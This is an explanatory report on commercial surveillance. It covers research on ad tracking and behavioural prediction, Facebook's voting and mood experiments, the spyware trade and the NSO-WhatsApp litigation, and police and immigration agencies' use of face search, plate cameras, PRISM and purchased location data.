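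One of the researchers works for Meta. In a 2023 presentation of the study, Wernerfelt and colleagues warned that they had held advertising prices fixed and put no value on users' privacy. If every shop lost the data at once, advertising might become cheaper and Meta might find another way to predict purchases. Their figure may be too low in another respect, because Meta has also begun using the data to personalise people's feeds and its AI's responses, as reported in EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*.

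In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them, and many users refused. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Guy Aridor and colleagues, found that the click-through rate on the Meta advertisements that depended most on tracking data fell by 37 per cent. Online shops that had relied heavily on Meta then earned between 8 and 40 per cent less than shops that had relied on it less, and smaller firms bore most of the loss. According to UCLA Anderson Review's report on the research, advertisers moved money to Google, which could still track people through its own search engine, maps, email and video.

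These losses are relative, so some of the missing sales may have gone to other shops. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2024) looked at whole industries and found that those most exposed to Apple's change ended up with fewer businesses and higher prices. It used Meta's own data and Wernerfelt co-wrote it, but the result suggests that customers lost something too.

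App makers adapted better than the shops. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, revised June 2026) found that the number of iPhone apps dipped but soon recovered, with no meaningful change in users' ratings. According to PPC Land, the economist Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years and found that developers had not started charging for them, contrary to what many people had expected, and that the apps collected more data than before.

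### What Likes reveal

Advertisers can profit from predictions that are usually wrong, but some predictions about individuals are surprisingly good. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel gave an early demonstration in 2013, using data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and answered questionnaires. A Like is a click endorsing something, such as a band, film or brand. The researchers used software to condense about 55,000 different Likes into 100 patterns of things people tended to like together. They then trained a statistical model to predict people's traits from these patterns and tested it on volunteers whose data had not been used to train it.

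Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time, although fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page. It could distinguish Democrats from Republicans 85 per cent of the time. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason.

Despite the 88 per cent figure, the program can be wrong about most of the men it identifies as gay. Suppose that four men in every hundred are gay and the program picks out the ten with the highest scores. At least six of those ten are heterosexual, however good the scores are. Such mistakes matter little to an advertiser, but in a country that punishes homosexuality they could be as dangerous as the correct guesses.

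Personality is harder to predict. Researchers usually report a correlation, which is 0 when a prediction is useless and 1 when it is perfect. A review by Danny Azucar and colleagues, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, pooled studies of social media data and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted income among 2,623 Americans with a correlation of 0.43. Squaring this figure gives the share of the differences in income that the model accounts for, about 18 per cent. Such a prediction is useful to a company that knows nothing else about a person, but it can't replace a record of their actual income. Language models can now make guesses of this kind from ordinary text.

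### From prediction to influence

A company may know that someone is probably an extravert and still be unable to change what they do. Facebook ran the largest early test on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, which Robert Bond and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2012. About 60 million Americans saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. About 600,000 others saw the message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message. The researchers checked public voting records for about six million people. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, while the message without faces had no effect. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 additional votes, most of them from friends of the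 people who had seen the message.

In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, despite the many other campaigns urging people to vote. A reminder may work partly by telling people something they did not know. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), 267 people saw voting reminders on a simulated Facebook, and the number who said they had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131. The study measured knowledge and intentions, not actual voting.

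Facebook's second famous experiment concerned mood. For a week in January 2012, the Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academics changed the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. The software left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative ones for another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, a tiny effect of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. They may also have been copying their friends' tone without feeling any different. When the results appeared in 2014, there was a public outcry, which was reasonable, and the journal published a statement of concern about the lack of consent.

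In 2017, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues came closer to what Zuboff fears by matching advertisements to personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by Likes associated with being outgoing or reserved. In the largest of three campaigns, a British beauty shop showed women either a lively advertisement about dancing or a quiet one about beauty that does not need to shout. Women whose advertisement matched their inferred personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something. The campaign reached some 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, matching produced roughly 80 extra sales.

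Even this may exaggerate the effect. In a reply published in 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that the researchers chose an audience, but Facebook's software then showed each advertisement to the people within it who seemed most likely to respond, rather than to a random selection. The women who saw the lively version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one in ways unrelated to personality. Matz and colleagues answered that the software was very unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three campaigns. They may be right, but without a randomised test nobody can safely credit the whole difference to personality.

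Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) have since run such a test on political advertising, removing it from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or polarisation. This does not rule out small effects, or larger ones from a campaign as narrowly targeted as Trump's in Milwaukee.

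### Small effects on many people

An increase of 0.39 percentage points means that about one person in 256 voted because of Facebook's message. This is not control over individuals, but it could decide a close election if the platform sent the message only to one side's supporters. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described this possibility in 2014. If a platform reminded a million supporters of one candidate to vote and the effect was the same size, that candidate would gain about 3,900 votes. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Few people would notice, because each user would see only an ordinary reminder.

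However, the platform would not know which 3,900 people it had influenced, and it could not make any particular one of them vote. Unlike the Thought Police, who needed Winston himself to obey, an advertiser needs only to raise the average response slightly. The evidence that advertisers can do this also shows how little they can influence any given person. Experiments like these test one message for a short time, so they cannot measure what years of personalised feeds do to someone. They also all took place before chatbots could answer a person's objections.

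### Is monopoly the real problem?

The writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff has believed the companies' marketing about themselves. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he notes that most claims about the power of targeted advertising come from firms that sell it. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who are already interested. Someone who sees a fridge advertisement while shopping for a fridge did not need persuading, and a racist group that advertises online mostly reaches people who were already sympathetic. He adds that when a new persuasion technique does work, people get used to it and it stops working.

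Doctorow thinks the companies' real power comes from dominating their markets. If most people use one search engine, whatever it puts first will seem true or important to them, even without psychological profiling. He blames American governments since about 1980, which let large companies buy their rivals. Google bought YouTube and the advertising firm DoubleClick, and Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. A company this rich can lobby against privacy laws, and its users cannot easily leave because their friends are all there. Doctorow would break up the largest companies and require them to let rival services connect to theirs, so that someone could leave Facebook and still write to friends who use it.

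The courts have given this view mixed support. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in November 2025 another rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking.

Zuboff makes a good case that breaking up a surveillance capitalist would produce several smaller ones. In her theory, competition drives the extraction imperative, and data brokers, who have many competitors, are hardly more careful with people's data than Google. She can also reply that companies can steer people without changing their minds. Pokémon Go sent players to particular shops without persuading them of anything, and a car that won't start prevents its driver from using it, whatever the driver thinks. But these cases depend on having a device in the right place, and the Pokémon Go players had chosen to play.

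The experiments on persuasion support Doctorow. Companies may be keeping better results secret, but that is a reason to make them publish, not to assume that the results are frightening. Zuboff is right that more competition alone would not bring more privacy. Doctorow's concern about power also applies to privacy measures, since Apple's tracking rules hurt Meta and small shops while advertisers spent more with Google. Kircher and colleagues suspect that such measures have affected competition more than they have protected users.

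### What people get in return

The economic defence of these companies is that advertising pays for services that people value highly and get for free. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked large samples of Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. To test such answers with real money, the economists paid some Facebook users to leave for a month. The median user wanted about $48 for the month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Meta's advertising revenue in 2025 was about $56 for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its apps every day, so by this measure many users get far more from the company than it makes from them.

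This is a strong argument for search engines and maps, but it does not show that they need behavioural data. Google can still match advertisements to search terms, and newspapers carried advertisements for centuries without tracking their readers. The defence is strongest where a service has no other way to earn money. Kircher and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that makers produced considerably fewer children's videos when YouTube stopped targeted advertising on them. The free apps that survived Apple's prompt are evidence against this defence, although many may have survived by collecting data in other ways.

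Studies of people who leave social media complicate the argument further. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to stay off it for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family, and they knew less about the news. They also reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These gains are small, but they are strange given that people had demanded money to give up the service.

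People may stay on social media partly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would need to be paid $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. The same students would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. This suggests that the payment users would accept to leave by themselves is a poor measure of what social media is worth to them. The objection does not apply to search engines or maps, which are just as useful to someone whose friends have stopped using them.

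## Who sells spyware and other surveillance tools to governments?

Commercial spyware companies sell to governments that want to know everything about one person, such as a kidnapper or the source of an embarrassing newspaper story. Governments will pay far more for that access than advertisers, who can make money by knowing a little about each of millions of people. Other companies sell police forces tools to search for a face, follow a car or combine files the police already hold.

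The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Chapman (2025) reports in *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* that Pegasus can switch on a phone's camera and microphone and read the data stored on it. It can also read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. WhatsApp scrambles each message so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it, but the phone has to unscramble the message for its owner, and spyware on the phone can read it then.

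Spyware usually gets in through a flaw in the phone's software. Some versions need the owner to tap a link, while the most expensive, known as zero-click, require no action from the owner. When Apple or Google fixes the flaw, the spyware stops working until its makers find another. Governments therefore pay for continuing access, much as they would for a software subscription.

### What a licence costs

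NSO's prices became public during a lawsuit that WhatsApp, which Meta owns, brought against it in an American court. According to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp*, an NSO executive testified that European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to hack 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million or $2 million. Court records showed that the CIA and the FBI had together paid NSO $7.6 million. The New York Times had earlier reported that the FBI bought Pegasus for testing and that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase.

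The standard price comes to about $467,000 for each of the 15 phones an agency can watch at once. The cost per person falls if the agency switches from one phone to another. If the fee covered a year and the agency watched each phone for a month, it could watch 180 people at about $39,000 each. At that rate, watching each of Oceania's 45 million Party members for a month would cost about $1.75 trillion, so spyware at these prices suits a government that already knows whom it wants to watch.

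### Investors, flaw sellers and middlemen

Spyware developers often buy the software flaws their products exploit. Crowdfense, which buys flaws from researchers and sells them to governments and their suppliers, advertised in 2024 that it would pay $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. One flaw could cost as much as a standard Pegasus licence. A developer can use the flaw for all its customers until Apple fixes it, while a police force could use it only for its own cases.

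Brokers and resellers connect the developer to the buyer. For example, a local security company with friends in an interior ministry might win a contract to supply spyware, buy the licence from the developer's subsidiary in a third country and add its own margin. The ministry's accounts would then name only the local company, and the developer's accounts may name only the subsidiary. In 2024 Amnesty International traced sales to Indonesia that passed through companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

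The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), the fullest public map of the spyware trade. Of these entities, 49 were spyware vendors, and the rest were investors, suppliers, holding companies, subsidiaries, partners and named individuals.

The second edition, Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025), added 20 American investors, which brought their number to 31 and made the United States the country with the most investors in the sample. This ranking is a poor guide to how much money came from each country because it counts investors, not dollars. A third study, Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), called brokers and resellers "essential enablers" of the trade and described their secrecy as a gap in current policy. A government that licenses an export needs to know who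 will use the product, and a chain of resellers can hide the user's identity.

### NSO Group and WhatsApp

In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. Trial documents reported by The Hacker News (2025) show targets in 51 countries, including 456 people in Mexico, 100 in India and 82 in Bahrain. NSO argued for years that it was immune from the lawsuit because it worked for foreign governments, until the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

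The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in December 2024. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found NSO had broken federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO's system had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019. These messages linked the Israeli company's attacks on phones around the world to the United States.

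In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167.3 million as punishment. In October Judge Hamilton reduced the punishment to nine times the losses, about $4 million, for a total of $4,447,190. A larger award would have required her to find NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", and she thought there had not yet been enough cases about smartphone surveillance to do so.

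She also issued a permanent injunction, which probably matters more to NSO than the money. It bars the company from targeting WhatsApp or its users, opening WhatsApp accounts without permission and selling any technology that interacts with the app. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The same month, American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control of the company. NSO appealed in November. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reported that Hamilton refused in December to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

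WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026 and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Muncaster (2026) reports in *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts* that users had reported phishing messages, which WhatsApp linked to NSO. Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO but did not disclose in detail how he had found them. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. She found that WhatsApp had failed to prove that NSO violated the injunction, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed it.

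WhatsApp feared that explaining its methods would teach spyware firms to avoid them, and Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". A court can examine evidence in private, which would partly answer this objection, but NSO's lawyers would normally have to see it too. The injunction will be hard to enforce because NSO's business depends on avoiding detection.

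According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), NSO is appealing against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in support of liability, and the Committee to Protect Journalists joined ten other groups in defending the injunction (CPJ, 2026). In its August reply, NSO argued that if the judges reverse any part of the judgment, they should also cancel the award of legal fees to WhatsApp, as MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reported. The injunction remains in force while the appeal is pending.

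The people whose phones were targeted have had less success than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 the federal trial court in northern California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The Knight Institute, which represents the journalists, says in *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they will appeal.

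### Do the companies control their customers?

NSO says that it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that it stops any abuse it discovers. Governments give similar reasons for buying spyware, and argue that because criminals use encrypted apps, police can no longer learn much through a court order to a telephone company. Mexican officials have credited Pegasus with helping them catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. During the WhatsApp case, NSO disclosed that it had cut off ten customers for abuse. This supports its claim to act on misconduct, but also means that at least ten governments passed its checks and then misused the product.

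Nobody can say what share of spyware use is abusive. Police rarely announce how they caught a terrorist, and the known victims are mostly the kinds of people who ask Citizen Lab to examine their phones, which terrorists don't do. The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp* reports that NSO was unable to give the court details of what its clients had been trying to do in the 2019 attacks. This weakens any claim by NSO that it supervises its clients.

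Serbia is the latest test of these assurances. A student-led protest movement has grown there since a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, found 14 spyware targets, including a member of parliament. The attacks came as the March 2026 local elections approached. Citizen Lab found Pegasus on one student activist's phone.

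In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) also reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. Apple had also warned Rade Bajić, who worked on the prosecution of officials over a planned Trump hotel in Belgrade, that he was a target. The announcement came six days before the parliamentary election (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). Forensic analysis can often identify the spyware but seldom the customer, so it does not prove that the Serbian government ordered the Pegasus attacks, though it is hard to think of another government with as much reason to target these people.

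Poland has gone furthest in investigating its own use of spyware. In 2024 prosecutors counted 578 people whom Polish agencies had targeted with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been ordinary criminal suspects, but others were opponents of the government. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign, says agents took 85,000 messages covering ten years and national television broadcast altered versions of them.

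In December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, made a new accusation, writing that Pegasus's owner, NSO Group, "had full access" to what the previous government had collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has always said that only its customers operate Pegasus and see the results. But according to unsealed filings in the WhatsApp case, quoted by Forbidden Stories, customers "only push a button". Amnesty International says that NSO's internal documents show the company running the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitoring customers' systems. None of this proves that NSO staff read Tusk's messages, but it suggests that the company does part of the operator's job.

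Amnesty International has stronger evidence about Intellexa, which sells a rival product called Predator. Amnesty found signs that Intellexa kept remote access to its customers' systems. On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended while they appeal. Nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance, and the Greek government denies buying Predator.

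In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 users that somebody had targeted them with Graphite, spyware from Paragon Solutions, an Israeli firm that presents itself as more careful than NSO. The targets included Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who help to rescue migrants at sea. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee confirmed that Italian intelligence services had spied on both men and another activist, David Yambio, but judged the surveillance lawful. The three dispute the reasons given. Paragon had ended its Italian contracts after a journalist, Francesco Cancellato, also turned out to be a target. The committee found no evidence that Italian services had spied on him.

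### Controls on the spyware trade

The Commerce Department's Entity List is one of three main measures the United States has used. In November 2021 the department listed NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, which bars them from receiving American goods and technology without a licence. The department refuses them licences by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). It added Intellexa in 2023. The Record reports that NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt after its listing and that creditors later foreclosed on its parent company. NSO already had financial problems, but the listing clearly hurt it. The listing restricts what Americans may sell to NSO but does not forbid them to buy the company, as Simonds's group did.

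President Biden's executive order of March 2023 forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware only if it poses a significant security risk to the United States or foreign governments are likely to misuse it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024, and the government paused the contract within weeks to check that it complied with the order. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. By then Paragon belonged to an American investment firm, which may have made it look like less of a security risk. In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters asked ICE to explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026).

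The third measure is financial sanctions, which the Treasury imposed on Dilian and others linked to Intellexa in 2024. The sanctions froze any American assets they had and barred Americans from doing business with them. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people from the sanctions list. One of them, Sara Hamou, was among the four people the Greek court convicted two months later.

In 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of international talks about commercial hacking tools. The following year more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice under which states should set rules for their own use of these tools, supervise that use and consider human rights when they license exports. Israel, where many leading vendors are based, did not endorse it.

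European Union law requires a licence to export surveillance technology from the Union, but national governments issue the licences. Greece, for example, allowed Intellexa to sell Predator to Madagascar. In 2023 the European Parliament asked for tighter safeguards, for people to be told if they had been under surveillance, and for a fund to cover victims' legal costs. Saskia Bricmont, a member of its inquiry committee, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". The European Media Freedom Act is a partial exception. Since August 2025 it has limited the use of spyware against journalists to investigations of serious crimes, normally with a judge's approval. It would not have protected Brejza, because he is a politician.

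These controls have raised costs for some companies. They have done little to stop governments using spyware, because the governments that would have to enforce the rules also buy it.

### Faces, number plates and doorbells

Police forces use spyware on few people, but they use other commercial tools every day. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of photographs from public websites. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of a suspect, the software finds the faces with the most similar numbers and shows where on the web each photograph came from.

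Searching so many photographs turns up lookalikes. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of 50 billion photographs would still produce 50,000 false matches. The software shows the closest matches, and the police have to check them. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a Louisiana detective reportedly relied on a Clearview match. He spent six days in jail.

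European privacy regulators ruled that Clearview had collected the photographs illegally. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million when the company failed to comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, for a total of about €96 million. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, says EU law doesn't apply to it and has not paid. Such fines have little effect on a company with no European assets to seize. In September 2025, ICE signed a contract with Clearview worth up to $9.2 million.

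Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, rents out cameras that photograph every passing car and record its number plate, make and colour. Each camera costs roughly $3,000 a year, so a town can rent 20 for about $60,000 a year. More than 5,000 American police agencies use Flock, and many let other forces search their records. A force with 20 cameras can therefore look for a car across much of the country, and most of the system's value comes from this shared network.

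Sharing also makes it hard for a town to control how others use its cameras. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found that local police had run thousands of searches of Flock's network for immigration enforcement, sometimes as a favour to federal agents. It also reported that a Texas officer had searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Flock says its customers own their data and decide whether to share it. It ended its trials with federal agencies that summer, and several cities have since cancelled their contracts.

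Ring, a doorbell company owned by Amazon, sells cameras to householders. Until January 2024, police could use Ring's app to ask everyone in an area for recordings. In October 2025, Ring announced a partnership with Flock that would have allowed similar requests, but the companies dropped it in February 2026. Days earlier, a Super Bowl advertisement had shown neighbours' doorbells searching for a lost dog, and many viewers saw that the same feature could search for a person. The Party in Orwell's novel had to train its amateur spies, whereas Ring's customers buy their own cameras, usually to catch parcel thieves.

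### What immigration agents buy

Palantir, whose early backers included the CIA's investment fund, sells software that connects records from separate databases. An immigration agency may hold visa applications in one system, arrests in another and addresses in a third. The software links records that seem to be about the same person and shows them together, much as a data broker matched Anna Kowalski's loyalty card to her phone. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that ICE uses Palantir's software to map homes and pays contractors bonuses for finding immigrants. About two in three of the people ICE arrests on the street have no criminal record.

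Palantir says it neither collects nor sells personal data, and its customers control what goes into the system. It also points out that its software logs what each user looks at, which can expose misuse. In these ways it differs from Clearview, which built its own database. But the logs help only if somebody outside the agency can inspect them, and combining lawful records can reveal where a person lives and works even if no single record does.

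| Company | What ICE buys | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Phone spyware | $2 million, signed in 2024 |
| Clearview AI | Face search | Up to $9.2 million, signed in 2025 |
| Palantir | Software for managing deportations | $30 million, signed in 2025 |
| Cellebrite | Tools for extracting data from phones | $96 million over five years, from 2026 |

The Cellebrite contract is the largest of these. It is 170 per cent bigger than the $35.5 million deal that ICE signed with the Israeli company in 2019, according to *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026). In September 2026 ICE also awarded a disputed surveillance contract to the information company Thomson Reuters, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026). *ICE seeks 1,500 intelligence analysts for AI surveillance and biometric tracking* (YAC News,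 2026) reports that the agency wants to hire 1,500 analysts, again through contractors.

### Why governments don't build their own

Cost is the simplest reason governments buy these tools instead of building them. Suppose it takes $30 million a year in engineers and newly found flaws to keep a phone attack working. A country that built its own attack to watch 15 phones would have to spend the whole amount. A company with ten such customers can charge each of them $7 million, collect $70 million and make a large profit. The calculation is different for the United States and China, which have enough targets and engineers to justify their own hacking units, though even the FBI and the CIA have paid NSO.

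A vendor may also have something its customers could not easily create. Flock has cameras in thousands of towns, and Clearview has a database of billions of photographs. Few elected officials would propose that the government copy that many photographs of people who are not suspected of anything, but paying a company for access is a smaller and less visible decision.

Buying surveillance tools from companies also spreads the responsibility for their use. A vendor can say that the customer chose the targets, and the customer can say that it bought a legal product and must keep the details secret. In Greece, a court has convicted the sellers, but the people who gave the orders remain unknown. This gives governments less reason to stop buying from companies, though it may not be why they do so.

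Buyers give up some control in return. Paragon could end its contracts in Italy, and Tusk suspects that NSO could read his messages. Some governments therefore use both approaches. Amnesty International thinks that the Serbian authorities install NoviSpy, a spyware program for Android, on the phones of people in detention. Police who already have the phone don't need a $7 million flaw to get into it remotely. In 2024 Amnesty found that they had unlocked some of the phones with Cellebrite's tools, and Cellebrite later stopped some Serbian customers from using its products.

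## How do governments get data that companies have collected?

Spyware takes data from a person's phone, and it is so expensive that governments use it on relatively few people. Companies already hold much of the same information about almost everyone, including whom they write to and where their phones have been. A government can order a company to hand over its records, ask for them, or buy them. American law treats these methods very differently, even when they produce the same record.

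### Orders: the PRISM programme

In an ordinary American criminal case, police who want to read a suspect's emails must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The judge then signs a warrant, which the email company must obey. Companies must also obey orders under PRISM, the NSA programme that Snowden disclosed in 2013, but no judge approves the individual targets, who are foreigners outside the United States.

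If the NSA wants the messages of a foreign arms dealer who uses Gmail, an analyst records the reasons for thinking that he is a foreigner abroad and has useful information. The government then sends Google his email address, and Google must supply the messages he sends and receives, including any he exchanges with a cousin in Chicago. NSA slides about this program, called PRISM, listed nine companies, among them Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", which the companies denied. A federal oversight board supported them in 2014, reporting that the government sends addresses and the companies send back data. A judge wrote in 2011 that the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, about nine-tenths of them through PRISM.

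Yahoo argued in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that its orders to hand over messages violated its users' constitutional rights. The government asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day if it did not comply. Yahoo lost in 2008 and could not discuss the case until officials declassified the papers in 2014. Its resistance does not fit Foster and McChesney's picture of companies and the state as partners, but Yahoo had the messages only because it kept them for its own business.

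### Requests: the telephone companies after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect international calls and emails without court orders, along with records of calls within the United States. AT&T and other telephone companies cooperated after receiving letters saying that the president had approved the programme. Qwest, a smaller company, declined because the government would not seek a court's approval, according to its former chief executive's lawyer.

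The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and customers sued the companies. In 2008 Congress gave them immunity from these lawsuits. The same law created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allowed the government to order companies to provide much of what it had previously requested.

Companies can voluntarily give data to the government in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. In July 2022 Amazon told a senator that it had given police recordings from Ring doorbells on this basis 11 times that year, without the owners' consent. The company has to decide quickly whether the emergency is real, largely on the word of the police. Sharing data this way may save a kidnapped child, but no judge checks the request beforehand.

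### Purchase: the route of one location record

A government can get the movements of the woman with the free weather app without any contact with her. Suppose she opens the app in the waiting room of a clinic. The ad space under the forecast is auctioned, and a bidder with little interest in winning saves her location and advertising identifier, then sells them to a larger data broker along with millions of other records.

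*Surveillance for Sale*, Resch's article in the magazine Criminal Legal News, describes how one such broker, Gravy Analytics, combined data from many suppliers. Its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to federal agencies. An analyst at one of these agencies can draw a box around the clinic on a map and ask which phones were inside it that morning. The software lists hers and shows where it is at night, which is usually enough to identify her. Nobody has to show that she did anything wrong, and nobody tells her about the search. The app's maker may not know where the record went either, since it dealt only with the exchange.

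US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has acknowledged that some of its commercial location data came from these auctions, according to a document that Resch cites. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained spreadsheets of the data CBP bought from Venntel. They contained about 113,000 location points from one area of the Southwest over three days in 2018, or 26 a minute. The union said the spreadsheets held only a small fraction of the data the agency could see.

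In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics and Venntel of unlawfully selling data on visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches. The settlement forbids such sales except for national security and law enforcement, so government agencies can buy this data more easily than advertisers can.

### What the agencies have admitted

In January 2022 a panel of advisers reported to Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, on what officials call commercially available information. Her office declassified the report in June 2023. The panel found that the intelligence agencies were buying a large amount of data that covered nearly everyone and could be used to blackmail, stalk or harass people. It recommended that the agencies work out what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a complete list. The panel thought it no longer made sense for intelligence rules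 to treat anything on public sale as less sensitive. It also observed that no government would have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had the same effect without government involvement.

Military agencies have made some of the clearest admissions that they buy such data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of the data, and the agency did not think it needed a warrant. In letters that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections but said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

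The immigration agencies CBP and ICE both bought location data from Venntel. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the two agencies and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules by using such data without the required assessments. One official had used the data to track colleagues. ICE bought a new location-tracking service in 2025.

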